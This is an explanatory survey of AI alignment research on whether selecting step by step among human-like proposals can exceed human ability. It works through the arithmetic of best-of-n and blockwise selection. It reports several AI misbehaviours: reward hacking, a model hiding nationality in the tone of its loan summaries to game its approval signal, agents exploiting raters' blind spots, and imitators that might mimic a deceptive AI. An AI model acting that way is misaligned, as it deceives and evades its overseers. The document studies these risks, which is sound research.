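# Selecting among human-like steps as a route to superhuman search

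## Imitation, approval, and selection among human-like proposals

An AI system that acts on its own needs a rule for choosing its next action. In reinforcement learning, the standard approach, designers specify a numerical reward and train the system to maximize it. AI safety researchers worry that a capable system may earn the reward in ways its designers did not want, a failure known as reward hacking. Two alternatives rely on human behavior or judgment instead: imitation, in which the system does what a human would do in its place, and approval-direction, in which it takes the action a human overseer would rate highest.

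A third scheme combines imitation and approval. A model trained to predict human behaviour suggests several actions that a person might take, and an evaluator chooses among them. Limiting the options to human-like actions is meant to keep the system safe, while the evaluator's choices are meant to improve its performance. Whether such a system could ever do much better than people is disputed, and depends largely on how often the evaluator chooses.

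### Doing what a human would do

Imitation is more common in machine learning than the name suggests. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out much of the early thinking on it in a series of blog posts. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copy human translators. Language models start out the same way, by learning to predict text that people wrote.

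The simplest imitator predicts what its user would do and does that. Christiano calls this agent a copycat in *Against mimicry*. He defines "what the user would do" by imagining the user operating the machine by remote control, so that the person's choices and the machine's come in the same format. A copycat is appealing for its safety, because it "never does anything you wouldn't do" and so will not plot to take over the world unless its user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the safety of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they answer six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten human extinction.

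But the assurance covers only a machine that can match the person, and Christiano gives an example of what can go wrong when it can't. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. Everyone wants the robot to stack the blocks, even slowly, but its best imitation is to fail every time, because the person sometimes fails and never stacks slowly. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, shows the difference. Always failing puts the robot ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, away from the person, while any slow stacking makes the divergence infinite.

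A model that writes text is less affected by this, because it works in the same medium as the people it imitates. But any skill it lacks still creates the same gap.

### Doing what an overseer would approve

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything because Arthur predicts his ratings. This solves the problem with the blocks, since Hugh would rate slow stacking highly even though he would never stack them slowly himself.

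Christiano also expects approval-direction to fail gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent will be lackadaisical. A system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has reason to hide the error from its users.

Arthur, the approval-directed agent, can make decisions no better than those of the weaker party, whether that is Arthur himself or Hugh, who rates his actions. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that are good. Hugh may also overrate some actions because he does not understand them, and an agent that searches for high ratings may find those actions. Christiano therefore suggests, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, using approval for weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation for very powerful ones, which can copy a person successfully. But real systems have uneven abilities,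 and one might be able to manipulate its user well before it could imitate that user.

Steven Byrnes restates the difficulty in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). A useful system would need billions or trillions of judgements, so a learned model must replace the human, and its judgements may differ from the human's. Even an accurate model is limited to the human's knowledge, so it has no basis for rating a plan in a branch of physics that does not exist yet.

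Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. MONA drops the second term. In its place goes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, so the agent maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current state, a the action, r_I the immediate reward and r_A the overseer's approval. The agent learns to plan ahead only in ways that the overseer already finds sensible.

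In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code. The MONA-trained model scored lower on the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of proper tests.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA can do better than imitation, but they acknowledge that it would struggle to find Move 37, because no overseer would have seen the point of it. The program AlphaGo played this move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant.

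### A proposer and an evaluator

The hybrid scheme uses imitation to suggest candidates and approval to choose among them. For example, a tenant might need a letter that will get the landlord to repair a broken boiler. The proposer, the model that suggests candidates, is trained on letters that tenants have written. The evaluator, which scores the candidates, could be the tenant, a housing lawyer, or a second model trained to predict the lawyer's opinion. In other fields it could be a chess engine or a proof checker, and it need not be limited to human ability.

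A step is the unit the evaluator chooses, such as a move in chess or a sentence in a letter. The simplest arrangement, called best-of-n or whole-solution selection, has no intermediate steps. The proposer writes n complete letters, say twenty, and the evaluator keeps the best one. In step-level selection, the proposer writes twenty opening sentences, the evaluator keeps one, the proposer writes twenty sentences that might follow it, and so on until the letter is complete.

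The evaluator's mistakes can do less damage in this scheme than in pure approval-direction. If the evaluator wrongly gives a high score to an odd string of words that no tenant would write, the proposer will almost never suggest it. But like imitation, the scheme can miss good actions that the person being imitated doesn't take. A proposer trained on the block-stacker suggests only stacking fast and knocking the pile over, so the evaluator cannot choose the slow method.

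### Meeting halfway

Christiano had already tried to combine the two ideas in another way. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* adds a third character, Eva, to Hugh and Arthur. In each round of a game, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses whose result is whose. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but must always complete the task. In generative adversarial networks, one model produces imitations and another learns to detect them. Christiano's game extends this set-up by having the human adapt as well.

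With the blocks, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, and Arthur would then have a success it could copy. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a companion post, describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI cannot learn to. Eva learns to identify the human by the star. An AI trained to satisfy her tries to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano proposes that the human look at what Eva has learned and stop collecting stars.

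The game is appealing for safety because only Hugh is trying to affect the world, while Arthur and Eva care only about the guessing. But the game can teach only what is in the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, as Christiano calls it. Each must be able to accomplish the task in a way that Eva cannot tell from the other's. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection cannot move at all. The intersection may therefore be much weaker than either of them, and Christiano relied on a further bootstrapping process, about which he was less confident, to build up from there.

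Selection among proposals requires a different pair of abilities. Christiano also calls Eva an evaluator, but she judges who did the work, while the evaluator in the hybrid scheme judges how good the work is. The proposer and this evaluator can produce good letters together even if the evaluator cannot write one and the proposer cannot tell which of its letters are good, as long as the proposer writes a good one often enough and the evaluator recognises it. The hybrid scheme loses the safety feature of Christiano's game, because its evaluator selects for good results.

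Later proposals often kept imitation and approval apart. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, lists them as separate versions of "amplification", a method in which a model learns from a human who can consult the model itself. However, one imitative version combines the two signals by training the model both to imitate and to lower an overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

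### The ceiling

Christiano observes in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that a classic method of learning from an expert's demonstrations will never outperform the expert. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman ability in many important fields. They argue that human ratings do not solve this problem, because when people judge actions in advance, without seeing the consequences, the agent usually meets an "impenetrable ceiling" and cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue.

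The best of many attempts beats a typical one, but the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that selection gains much for a model trained on human text. With one sample, the model performs like a random good person, and with many it might imitate an extremely capable biologist, or "that same biologist on their best day".

The claim is strongest if we assume that the proposer models human behaviour perfectly and that the evaluator never errs, which sets aside Silver and Sutton's point about raters. The evaluator still contributes no ideas, so every output is something the proposer wrote and a person might have written. If a person would produce a given solution with probability p, then n attempts will include it with probability at most np. A proof that one attempt in a trillion would produce has at most a one-in-a-million chance of appearing among a million attempts. On this view,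 a system that only selects among things humans might do can do no better than a very lucky human.

"A human" has to be read loosely here. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, sets out five ways in which pure imitation can beat people. A model that gives the average answer avoids the noise in individual answers. It can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. It can also interpolate between what different people know, bring better prior assumptions to the same data, or use knowledge that people have but cannot articulate. Cunningham found the theoretical case easier to make than the empirical one. Averaging also fits poorly with best-of-n, because it removes the variety among attempts that best-of-n relies on.

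Christiano has a separate reason for doubting that imitation stops at human level. The person being imitated can use AI tools, so the standard to match rises as the tools improve. Reasons like these put the ceiling above what any one unaided person could reach. The argument about selection still applies, but the person having a good day is now a very well-read and well-equipped one.

If the ceiling is real, it is good for safety, because the system's worst output would be roughly the worst that a capable person might do, and societies have long experience in dealing with capable people. But *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that this protection weakens as the number of samples grows. Rarer outputs differ more from the behaviour that made the proposer trustworthy. A model of human text can also imitate a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, and one of the rarer outputs might come from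 that imitation.

The ceiling limits how useful these systems can be. A tireless, consistent expert would be very valuable, but it would not find Move 37, and developers who want such moves would train their systems some other way. Silver and Sutton recommend rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material. Farquhar and colleagues found a hazard of that approach in a second experiment, in which a model had to summarise loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them. The data were built so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. When approval was based on a rater's judgement of the summary, the model ignored nationality. When approval came from running a fixed copy of the decision-maker and scoring its decision, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. A method that exceeded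 human ability while keeping to human-like actions would therefore be valuable, though it is unclear how much safety it would retain.

*Approval directed agents* contains an early hint of such a method. Christiano suggests that Hugh might rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, without rating the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these small decisions and each reflects long thought by Hugh, the resulting system "can be much smarter than Hugh". The argument for the ceiling assumes that the proposer completes each solution before the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator instead chooses after every sentence or move, the result may be one that no person was likely to produce, even though a person might have taken each step. It is unclear whether the ceiling still holds in that case.

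## What the argument claims, and what human-like and superhuman mean in it

The case for thinking that step-level selection breaks the ceiling appears to have no canonical statement. Pieced together from several partial versions, it has four premises:

1. The system takes every step from a set of human-like candidates, meaning steps that a person might plausibly take given everything before them.
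2. Some better-than-human solution exists whose steps would each be among those candidates.
3. An evaluator can tell which candidate helps.
4. The choices compound, so that a good step keeps its value as later steps build on it.

If all four hold, the full sequence of steps can be better than any a human would produce. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, and at each one people find the right step 10% of the time. Someone working alone gets all 40 right with probability 0.1^40, or 10^-40. If ten billion people made a billion attempts each, the chance of even one success would be about 1 in 10^21. But a proposer that imitates these people produces the right next step about once in ten samples. If the evaluator recognises it every time, the system solves the problem after about 400 samples.

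The coverage premise, that the good steps are all among the candidates, is a claim about the task and can be false. It fails for the robot stacking blocks, because no person stacks them slowly. It looks more plausible for mathematical proofs, where each line usually follows from earlier ones by a move that mathematicians know. But it still fails if a proof needs even one definition that nobody would think to write down.

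As stated, the premise requires only one good path, so it doesn't guarantee that the system can recover from a mistake. If the evaluator picks the wrong candidate at step 7, the system leaves that path, and there may be no good candidates at step 8. A stronger version would require good candidates in every state the system might reach.

Whether a step "helps" also depends on who will choose the later steps. A chess player who sacrifices a queen gains only by finding the moves that exploit the sacrifice, so a sacrifice that is right for a grandmaster may be wrong for a system that cannot find those moves.

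### Partial versions of the argument

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) discusses AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. The program learns a prior over moves, which predicts the move it will eventually play, and a value function, which predicts who will win. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, guided by both. It then trains the prior to predict the move that the search chose. A better prior makes the next search stronger, and the prior is then trained to predict that search's moves.

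Christiano treats this as an example of capability amplification, in which many calls to a weak decision-maker produce a stronger one. The example has a proposer, an evaluator and gains that compound, but its steps are not human-like, since the prior imitates the program's own search. Christiano does not recommend tree search as a route to safe AI. He writes that using it to achieve a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment", and he has more hope for letting a well-meaning system think longer or break a question into parts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed the second idea into a training method that combines solutions to easier subproblems. Selection does not combine solutions, so any improvement has to come from the evaluator's choices.

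A tool called Loom lets a person do step-level selection by hand. As *preface to simulacra and simulators* describes it, a language model writes several continuations of a text, the user picks which to continue, and the model writes several more from there. The user also sets the step size by choosing how many words each continuation has.

The closest formal result is in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent acts in an unknown environment that may contain traps, which are states where it permanently loses value. On each round, it can act for itself or let an advisor decide. In every state, the advisor must never enter a trap and must take an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some fixed ε. An earlier version of the theory required the advisor to favour the optimal action over all others, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning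 with a Merely Sane Advisor*.

The agent acts alone only if every hypothesis it still considers gives the advisor some chance of taking the same action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. Kosoy proves that the agent's total loss, compared with perfect play, grows more slowly than the time over which it plans. If that time becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total loss grows about 1,000-fold, so the bound on loss per round falls to about a tenth. The number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

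The advisor itself may perform very poorly. In an environment without traps, an advisor that picks at random among ten actions satisfies both conditions with ε = 5%, yet its average loss never shrinks. The agent still comes close to perfect play using only actions that this advisor might have taken.

Kosoy's theorem is good evidence that the form of the argument is sound, but it relies on strong assumptions. It covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The agent also observes the true reward after every round, which few evaluators of letters or research plans could provide. Finally, the theorem assumes the stronger version of coverage, in which every state has a good action available.

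### Human-like steps and human-like wholes

Suppose we call a step human-like if the proposer gives it a probability of at least ε after seeing everything before it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. So if each of n steps is human-like, we can conclude only that the whole sequence has a probability of at least ε^n. With ε at 10% and 40 steps, this lower bound is 10^-40, the same figure as in the earlier example.

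A low probability does not by itself make a whole sequence inhuman, because almost any long sequence is improbable. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on 16 million online chess games. In a random sample of 100 games played by the model, every game had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, but they were still ordinary games.

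A better test of the whole solution is whether someone could tell it from human work. Eva, the judge in Christiano's guessing game, could apply this test to the 40-step problem. She could infer little from one right step, since one person in ten would have taken it. But people get 4 of the 40 steps right on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. A solution with all 40 right is about 19 standard deviations above that average, so Eva would see at once that it wasn't human work, even though each step is human-like.

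Selecting for quality is only one way to get this result. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, though even that is too improbable to see in practice. Similarly, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that searching for the most probable continuation produces writing that is "bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops". It proposes sampling at random from the likelier words instead, to keep some of the variety of human writing.

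The implication also fails in the other direction, because people sometimes write a word to which a good model gave almost no probability. A screen that rejected every such word would reject much human work, probably including some of the most inventive.

Some arguments for the safety of imitation depend on the system's behavior as a whole being human-like. Cohen and Hutter reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be easy to distinguish from any human, and training discourages such differences. That reasoning does not apply to a system built to produce behavior that, as a whole, Eva could easily distinguish from a human's.

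### Three senses of superhuman

The argument concludes that the whole exceeds what any human would produce. This could mean that no individual would produce it, that it is better than the best individual's work, or that it is better than the work of organised groups.

A long enough sequence of human-like steps is enough to make something that no individual would produce, even with an evaluator that chooses at random. Karvonen's chess games were new in this sense, though the model's best version won only 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. This kind of novelty is interesting only when the whole is also good, as in the 40-step problem, which requires the premises about coverage and the evaluator to hold as well.

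Being better than the best individual requires some measure of quality, but it does not require novelty. A player who never blundered could win with familiar moves. Being better than the best individual does not always require an evaluator either. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves from records of human chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the records. They prove that low-temperature sampling, which favours the model's most likely moves, can produce this effect.

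The best player in a set of records may be far from the best in the world. To beat the world's best player, a system that selects among moves needs some candidates that are better than the champion's moves, and an evaluator that prefers them. The experts who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a blunder would have failed as evaluators, because they would have rejected it.

None of the premises, as stated, supports the claim that the system can outdo organised groups. Groups already select step by step. A committee drafts a contract clause by clause and strikes out the bad clauses, and a research field builds on the lemmas that survive review. The figure of 10^-40 is the chance that one person gets every step right without this kind of selection. A group with a reliable way to recognise right steps could solve the 40-step problem the same way the system does.

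To beat the group, the system would need an evaluator with better judgement than the group's, or it would need to take many more steps than the group has time for. Computers may well be fast and cheap enough to take those extra steps, but the argument would have to add that claim.

The comparison with individuals needs a similar correction, because a person usually considers several moves and rejects most of them before playing one. A proposer trained on records of play imitates the moves people chose after this process. The 10% in the example therefore has to be the rate at which people find the right step after thinking about it, and selection has less of an advantage over people who have time to revise.

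### When the step is a single letter

If steps can be any size, a step can be a single letter. People type every letter of the alphabet, so every possible text consists entirely of human-like steps, including a proof that no mathematician could find. Restricting the candidates to human-like steps then excludes nothing, so coverage is automatic and the evaluator can select any text letter by letter.

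This is why the definition of a human-like step includes everything before it. The letter *q* is common enough, but not after "the boiler is bro". Karvonen's chess model shows how much the earlier text can matter. It writes games one character at a time, from a set of 32 characters that are all common in chess records. It would produce nonsense if it ignored the earlier moves, but 99.8% of its moves were legal. Karvonen could also read the board from the model's internal activity, with 99.6% of squares correct, although nobody had given the model the rules.

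The next letter of a text is easier to predict when more of the preceding text is known. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that their uncertainty levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four language models. On ordinary web text, the next character kept getting easier to predict as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, and a growing share of characters became almost certain. For poetry, the improvement seemed to level off sooner.

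Even so, an enormous number of texts remain. *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate* cites a theorem of Shannon's about idealised sources of text. If each character carries H bits of information on average, almost every text of n characters that the source produces has a probability of about 2^(-Hn), so there are about 2^(Hn) such texts. At an illustrative half a bit per character, there are about 10^301 typical pages of 2,000 characters, out of some 10^2,863 possible strings of letters and spaces. Conditioning on the prefix removes nearly all the gibberish, but an evaluator still has far more pages to choose from than people could ever write.

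Conditioning also doesn't prevent small steps from adding up to an unlikely choice. Suppose a screen rejects any step with a probability below 1%. If each step is a word, the screen rejects a five-letter word that people would use here one time in a million, but if each step is a letter, the same word can pass, because five probabilities of about 6% multiply to about one in a million. To guarantee that every five-letter word has a probability of at least 1%, the screen would have to require about 40% for each letter, which would rule out many ordinary words because their first letters are rarely that predictable. A threshold for human-likeness therefore means little unless the step size is also specified.

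Small steps make coverage easier but evaluation harder. A housing lawyer can say which of two opening sentences is better for a letter to a landlord, but to say whether the letter should begin with *I* or *T*, the lawyer would have to imagine the sentences that might follow each. Making the steps larger reverses this tradeoff, and when the whole solution is one step, the scheme is best-of-n again. The argument needs a step size at which both premises hold, and there may not be one for every task.

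### States no person has reached

Selection changes the situations the proposer works in. After 20 well-chosen steps, the system may be at a chess position, or a point in a proof, that no person has ever reached. The phrase "what a human would do here" then has no clear meaning.

A step could be called human-like if a person shown the current position would take it. This definition works well for chess but less well for a half-finished proof, because a newcomer may not understand why the earlier lines are there. A step could also be called human-like if someone who had taken all the earlier steps would take it next. But if those steps are good enough, that someone is better than any person who has lived, and there is no fact about what they would do.

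Trained proposers tend towards the second reading, because earlier steps carry information about who took them. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that its model of human chess makes better predictions when it sees earlier positions, especially for weaker players, and suggests that the history reveals something about the player. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) observes that a chess language model tends to continue with weaker moves after weak or implausible ones, and with more accurate moves after strong play.

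Karvonen measured a large effect of this kind. From the normal starting position, the larger of two models won 69.6% of its games against the weakest Stockfish. When each game began with 20 random moves, it won 16.7%. Karvonen then added a vector representing high skill to the model's internal activity, which raised the win rate in these games to 43.2%. In normal games, the same vector raised it only to 72.3%. One explanation is that the random moves led the model to predict a weak player's moves, although it could play better. This probably does not explain the whole drop, because the random positions were also unfamiliar and some may already have been lost.

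This partly helps the selection argument. Good choices by the evaluator should lead the proposer to imitate stronger people, which makes the right step more likely as the work goes on. But the effect has to weaken near the top of the training data, where there are no stronger people to imitate. It can also work in reverse, since a few bad choices may lead the proposer to imitate someone worse.

The proposer also becomes less accurate in unfamiliar states. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that an imitator's small errors take it into states the expert rarely or never visited, where it makes larger errors. When actions are discrete, like chess moves or words, the extra error grows at most with the square of the number of steps, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*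 (2025), and a different training objective may remove the dependence on length. But these results describe an imitator that follows its own predictions and strays by accident. An evaluator pushes the system away from typical human behaviour at every step, so there is no reason to expect the same limits.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a more serious problem. Training teaches an imitator to give probability to whatever the person does, but it does not ensure that the imitator gives none to what the person would never do. Suppose a person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a 1% chance. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so training has almost nothing to correct, while the divergence from the imitator to the person is infinite. The action may therefore count as human-like by the imitator's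 probabilities, even though the person would never take it.

In a new situation, a careful imitator must give such actions some probability because it cannot yet rule them out. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives less weight to longer ones. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts that the person will do whatever earns nearly the highest reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so a twin that takes 20 more bits to write down keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight, however much training data there is.

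A factor of a millionth, or about 20 bits, gives less protection than it seems to because it applies only once. Each time the evaluator chooses a step that the twin predicted, the twin becomes more credible, and the proposer rates its next step as more human-like. Over 100 steps, 20 bits amount to a fifth of a bit per step, which corresponds to an average probability of about 87%. A screen set at 1% would stop the system if a single step accounted for all 20 bits. It might not if they were spread over several steps, since three steps at about 1% each also come to 20 bits.

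The theorem concerns reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence, but the reasoning extends to any evaluator that finds and rewards such steps. Because real proposers are not ideal imitators, Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent against a real language model, Mixtral. The agent exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad, though not catastrophic.

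As a remedy, they suggest an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain, much as Kosoy's agent delegates. This gives "what a human would do here" a definite meaning, because a human is present to decide. But a commenter on the post *Just Imitate Humans?* points out that people may behave unsafely in extreme or unusual circumstances. Kosoy's guarantee depends on an advisor who avoids traps in every state, including states that no person would have reached alone.

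## The cost of selecting whole solutions compared with selecting steps

A shorter version of the 40-step problem takes 20 steps. The proposer generates each needed step with probability 0.2, provided all the earlier steps were right. Its chance of writing the whole solution in a single attempt is 0.2^20, or about 10^-14.

With whole-solution selection, the proposer would write an average of 5^20 complete solutions, about 95 trillion, before producing the right one. If it wrote only 32, the chance that one of them was right would be about 3 in 10 trillion.

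Selecting steps works far better than selecting whole solutions for the same amount of generated text. Generating 32 candidates at each of 20 steps produces 640 steps, as many as 32 complete solutions contain. The probability that all 32 candidates at a given step are wrong is 0.8^32, or about 0.0008. If the evaluator picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, the system completes all 20 steps correctly with probability (1 − 0.0008)^20, or about 98%.

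The solution fails if any batch lacks the right step, so the batches have to be fairly large. With 16 candidates per step, the chance of success falls to 56%, and with eight it is under 3%. A system that drew one candidate at a time and moved on as soon as the evaluator accepted one would need fewer candidates, averaging five per step, or 100 in all. But its evaluator would have to determine whether each candidate is right, whereas choosing from a batch only requires ranking the right candidate first.

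Each extra step multiplies the cost of whole-solution selection by five. It adds only five proposals to the cost of step-level selection when the system draws candidates one at a time:

| Steps in the solution | Complete solutions needed, on average | Single steps needed with step-level selection, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 25 |
| 10 | about 10 million | 50 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 100 |
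| 40 | about 9 × 10^27 | 200 |

### What the comparison assumes

Selecting steps has a large advantage only when good solutions are very rare among the proposer's complete attempts. The example has only one right solution. If there were a million, all equally likely, selecting whole solutions would take about 95 million attempts instead of 95 trillion. For a letter to a landlord, almost any competent draft will do, so the best of 20 is probably good enough.

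The example also fixes the probability at 0.2 for every step, which ignores differences in skill. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand imitates an expert who finds each step half the time. The chance of a complete solution is then at least 0.001 × 0.5^20, or about one in a billion. That is roughly 90,000 times the chance in the original example, although the probability of the right first step has hardly changed. Multiplying average success rates can therefore make selecting whole solutions look much worse than it is.

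The most demanding assumption is that the evaluator never makes mistakes. Suppose the system draws candidates one at a time, and the evaluator accepts every right step and 1% of wrong steps. About 96% of the steps it accepts are right, so all 20 are right only 46% of the time. An evaluator of complete solutions would have to be far more accurate. Even if it accepted only one in every billion wrong solutions, it would accept about 95,000 wrong ones for every right one. But finished work is often easier to judge. A proof checker can verify a complete proof with certainty, but it cannot determine whether a valid first line will help complete the proof.

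### How far selection moves the proposer

KL divergence gives another way to compare the two methods. If p is the proposer's distribution over outputs and q is the distribution after selection, the divergence of q from p is

D(q‖p) = the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q.

Researchers often use this divergence to estimate how much of a model's original behaviour remains after selection. A divergence of zero means that selection has not changed the behaviour.

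For best-of-n, many papers give the divergence as ln n − (n−1)/n. The derivation assigns each output a percentile rank between 0 and 1 by score. The rank of an ordinary sample is uniformly distributed. The rank of the best of n samples has density nv^(n−1) at v, because the other n−1 samples must all fall below it. The divergence is the average of ln(nv^(n−1)) under that density. Since the average of ln v is −1/n, this equals ln n − (n−1)/n.

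The derivation treats ranks as continuous, but a language model has a finite number of possible outputs, each occupying an interval of ranks. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality. Selection favours the top of each interval over the bottom, and the formula counts this shift even though every rank in an interval gives the same output.

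A simple counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However many samples the system draws, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is its value when the system always chooses the good output. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats. The formula is nearly exact when samples rarely repeat, and too high when the best output is likely to appear several times among the n samples.

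Beirami and colleagues also bound the divergence when the system selects block by block. If it chooses the best of n candidates for each block, then

D ≤ (average number of blocks) × (ln n − (n−1)/n).

The bound grows in proportion to the number of blocks because the divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences of its parts. The bound is ln 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5 nats, for one best-of-32 choice and about 50 nats for 20 such choices.

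The actual figure in the 20-step example is lower, because the right step usually appears several times among 32 candidates. Selection raises its probability from 0.2 to nearly 1, moving the distribution about 1.6 nats per step, or 32 nats in all. The bound of 2.5 nats for one choice among 32 complete solutions can also be too high. If the evaluator can only tell right solutions from wrong ones, the 32 solutions almost always tie, and choosing among them barely changes the distribution.

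Whole-solution selection would also have to move the distribution by about 32 nats to produce the right solution reliably. The divergence depends only on the final distribution, and always producing an output that originally had probability 5^-20 gives a divergence of ln(5^20), or 32.2 nats. But whole-solution selection needs far more samples to get there. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, so its divergence cannot exceed ln n, and the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the divergence. Step-level selection reaches the same divergence in 20 small moves, each of which needs only a few candidates.

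Beirami and colleagues say that blockwise selection in effect scores exponentially many complete sequences. With 32 candidates at each of 20 steps, there are 32^20, or about 10^30, possible paths, but the system scores only 640 steps. At the first step it discards 31 of the 32 candidates, along with everything that might have followed them. Unless the system can look ahead or go back, whether it loses anything good depends entirely on the evaluator.

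### When every step earns credit

In the example, a solution with one wrong step out of 20 is worthless. Many tasks tolerate some errors, such as writing an essay, which may still be good with one weak paragraph. Partial credit might seem to make whole-solution selection workable, since the evaluator can learn something even from a flawed attempt.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses such a case. The proposer draws each of an output's m symbols independently, and the output's reward is the average of the symbols' rewards. If each symbol scores a point with probability 0.2, an output of 20 symbols scores four points on average, and the best of 32 such outputs scores about eight. Drawing 32 candidates for each symbol and keeping the best one yields almost all 20 points.

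The difference between selecting whole outputs and selecting steps grows with output length. High-scoring and low-scoring symbols tend to cancel out, so nearly all long outputs score close to the average, and choosing the best of them gains little. By Hoeffding's inequality, an output of m symbols beats the expected reward by ε with probability at most e^(−2mε²). The number of complete outputs needed for a given improvement therefore grows exponentially with m.

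Suppose we want half the symbols to earn a point instead of a fifth. With 200 symbols, the proposer would have to write at least 4 × 10^15 complete outputs, on average, to get one that good. Selecting one symbol at a time takes only four candidates per symbol, whatever the length, because at least one of the four earns a point 59% of the time.

The same paper shows that the difference comes from sampling alone. If we could calculate the ideal distribution directly, adjusting outputs symbol by symbol or as a whole would give exactly the same reward for the same KL divergence. The paper also proposes a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses at random while favouring high scores. When this method selects whole outputs, the number of samples its guarantee requires also grows exponentially with output length.

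The paper acknowledges that real language models don't draw symbols independently, that their rewards are almost certainly not additive, and that scoring every symbol may be impractical if each evaluation takes a lot of compute. The additive model also favours step-level selection because a symbol's value never depends on what follows, so the best-looking candidate is always the right one to keep. This is often untrue of chess moves and lines of proof.

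### A comparison on language models

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained a value function to predict the reward an unfinished response will receive if the model completes it unaided. The system samples K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats from there.

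In Mudgal and colleagues' first task, which was to write longer responses, choosing among six candidates for each block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing among 50 complete responses. They report that blockwise selection can match whole-response selection with as few as a tenth as many candidates. It also starts delivering text after the first block, whereas whole-response selection has to finish every candidate first.

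A tenfold saving is tiny next to the factor of a trillion in the 20-step example, but the experiment needed much less selection. The formula gives 2.9 nats for the best of 50 and 0.96 nats for the best of six, so three rounds of choosing the best of six add up to about the same amount. We would therefore expect this result if a typical response had about three blocks. Larger savings would require more blocks and a more ambitious goal.

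Blockwise selection did less well when quality was harder to measure. It made responses more helpful and harmless and improved summaries of Reddit posts, but in the main tests it did not match best-of-K on either task. This may be because its evaluator was less accurate. On held-out pairs of responses, the value function matched human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to score complete responses. When the researchers used a different proposer model without retraining the value function, blockwise selection matched best-of-K on helpfulness and harmlessness.

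They also found that smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and KL divergence. With a perfect evaluator, the search would need fewer samples if the steps were smaller. But a short block gives an imperfect evaluator little evidence to judge, and each choice, good or bad, moves the system further from the proposer's distribution. The experiment supports the claim that selecting steps saves samples, but suggests that a weak evaluator loses some of that saving.

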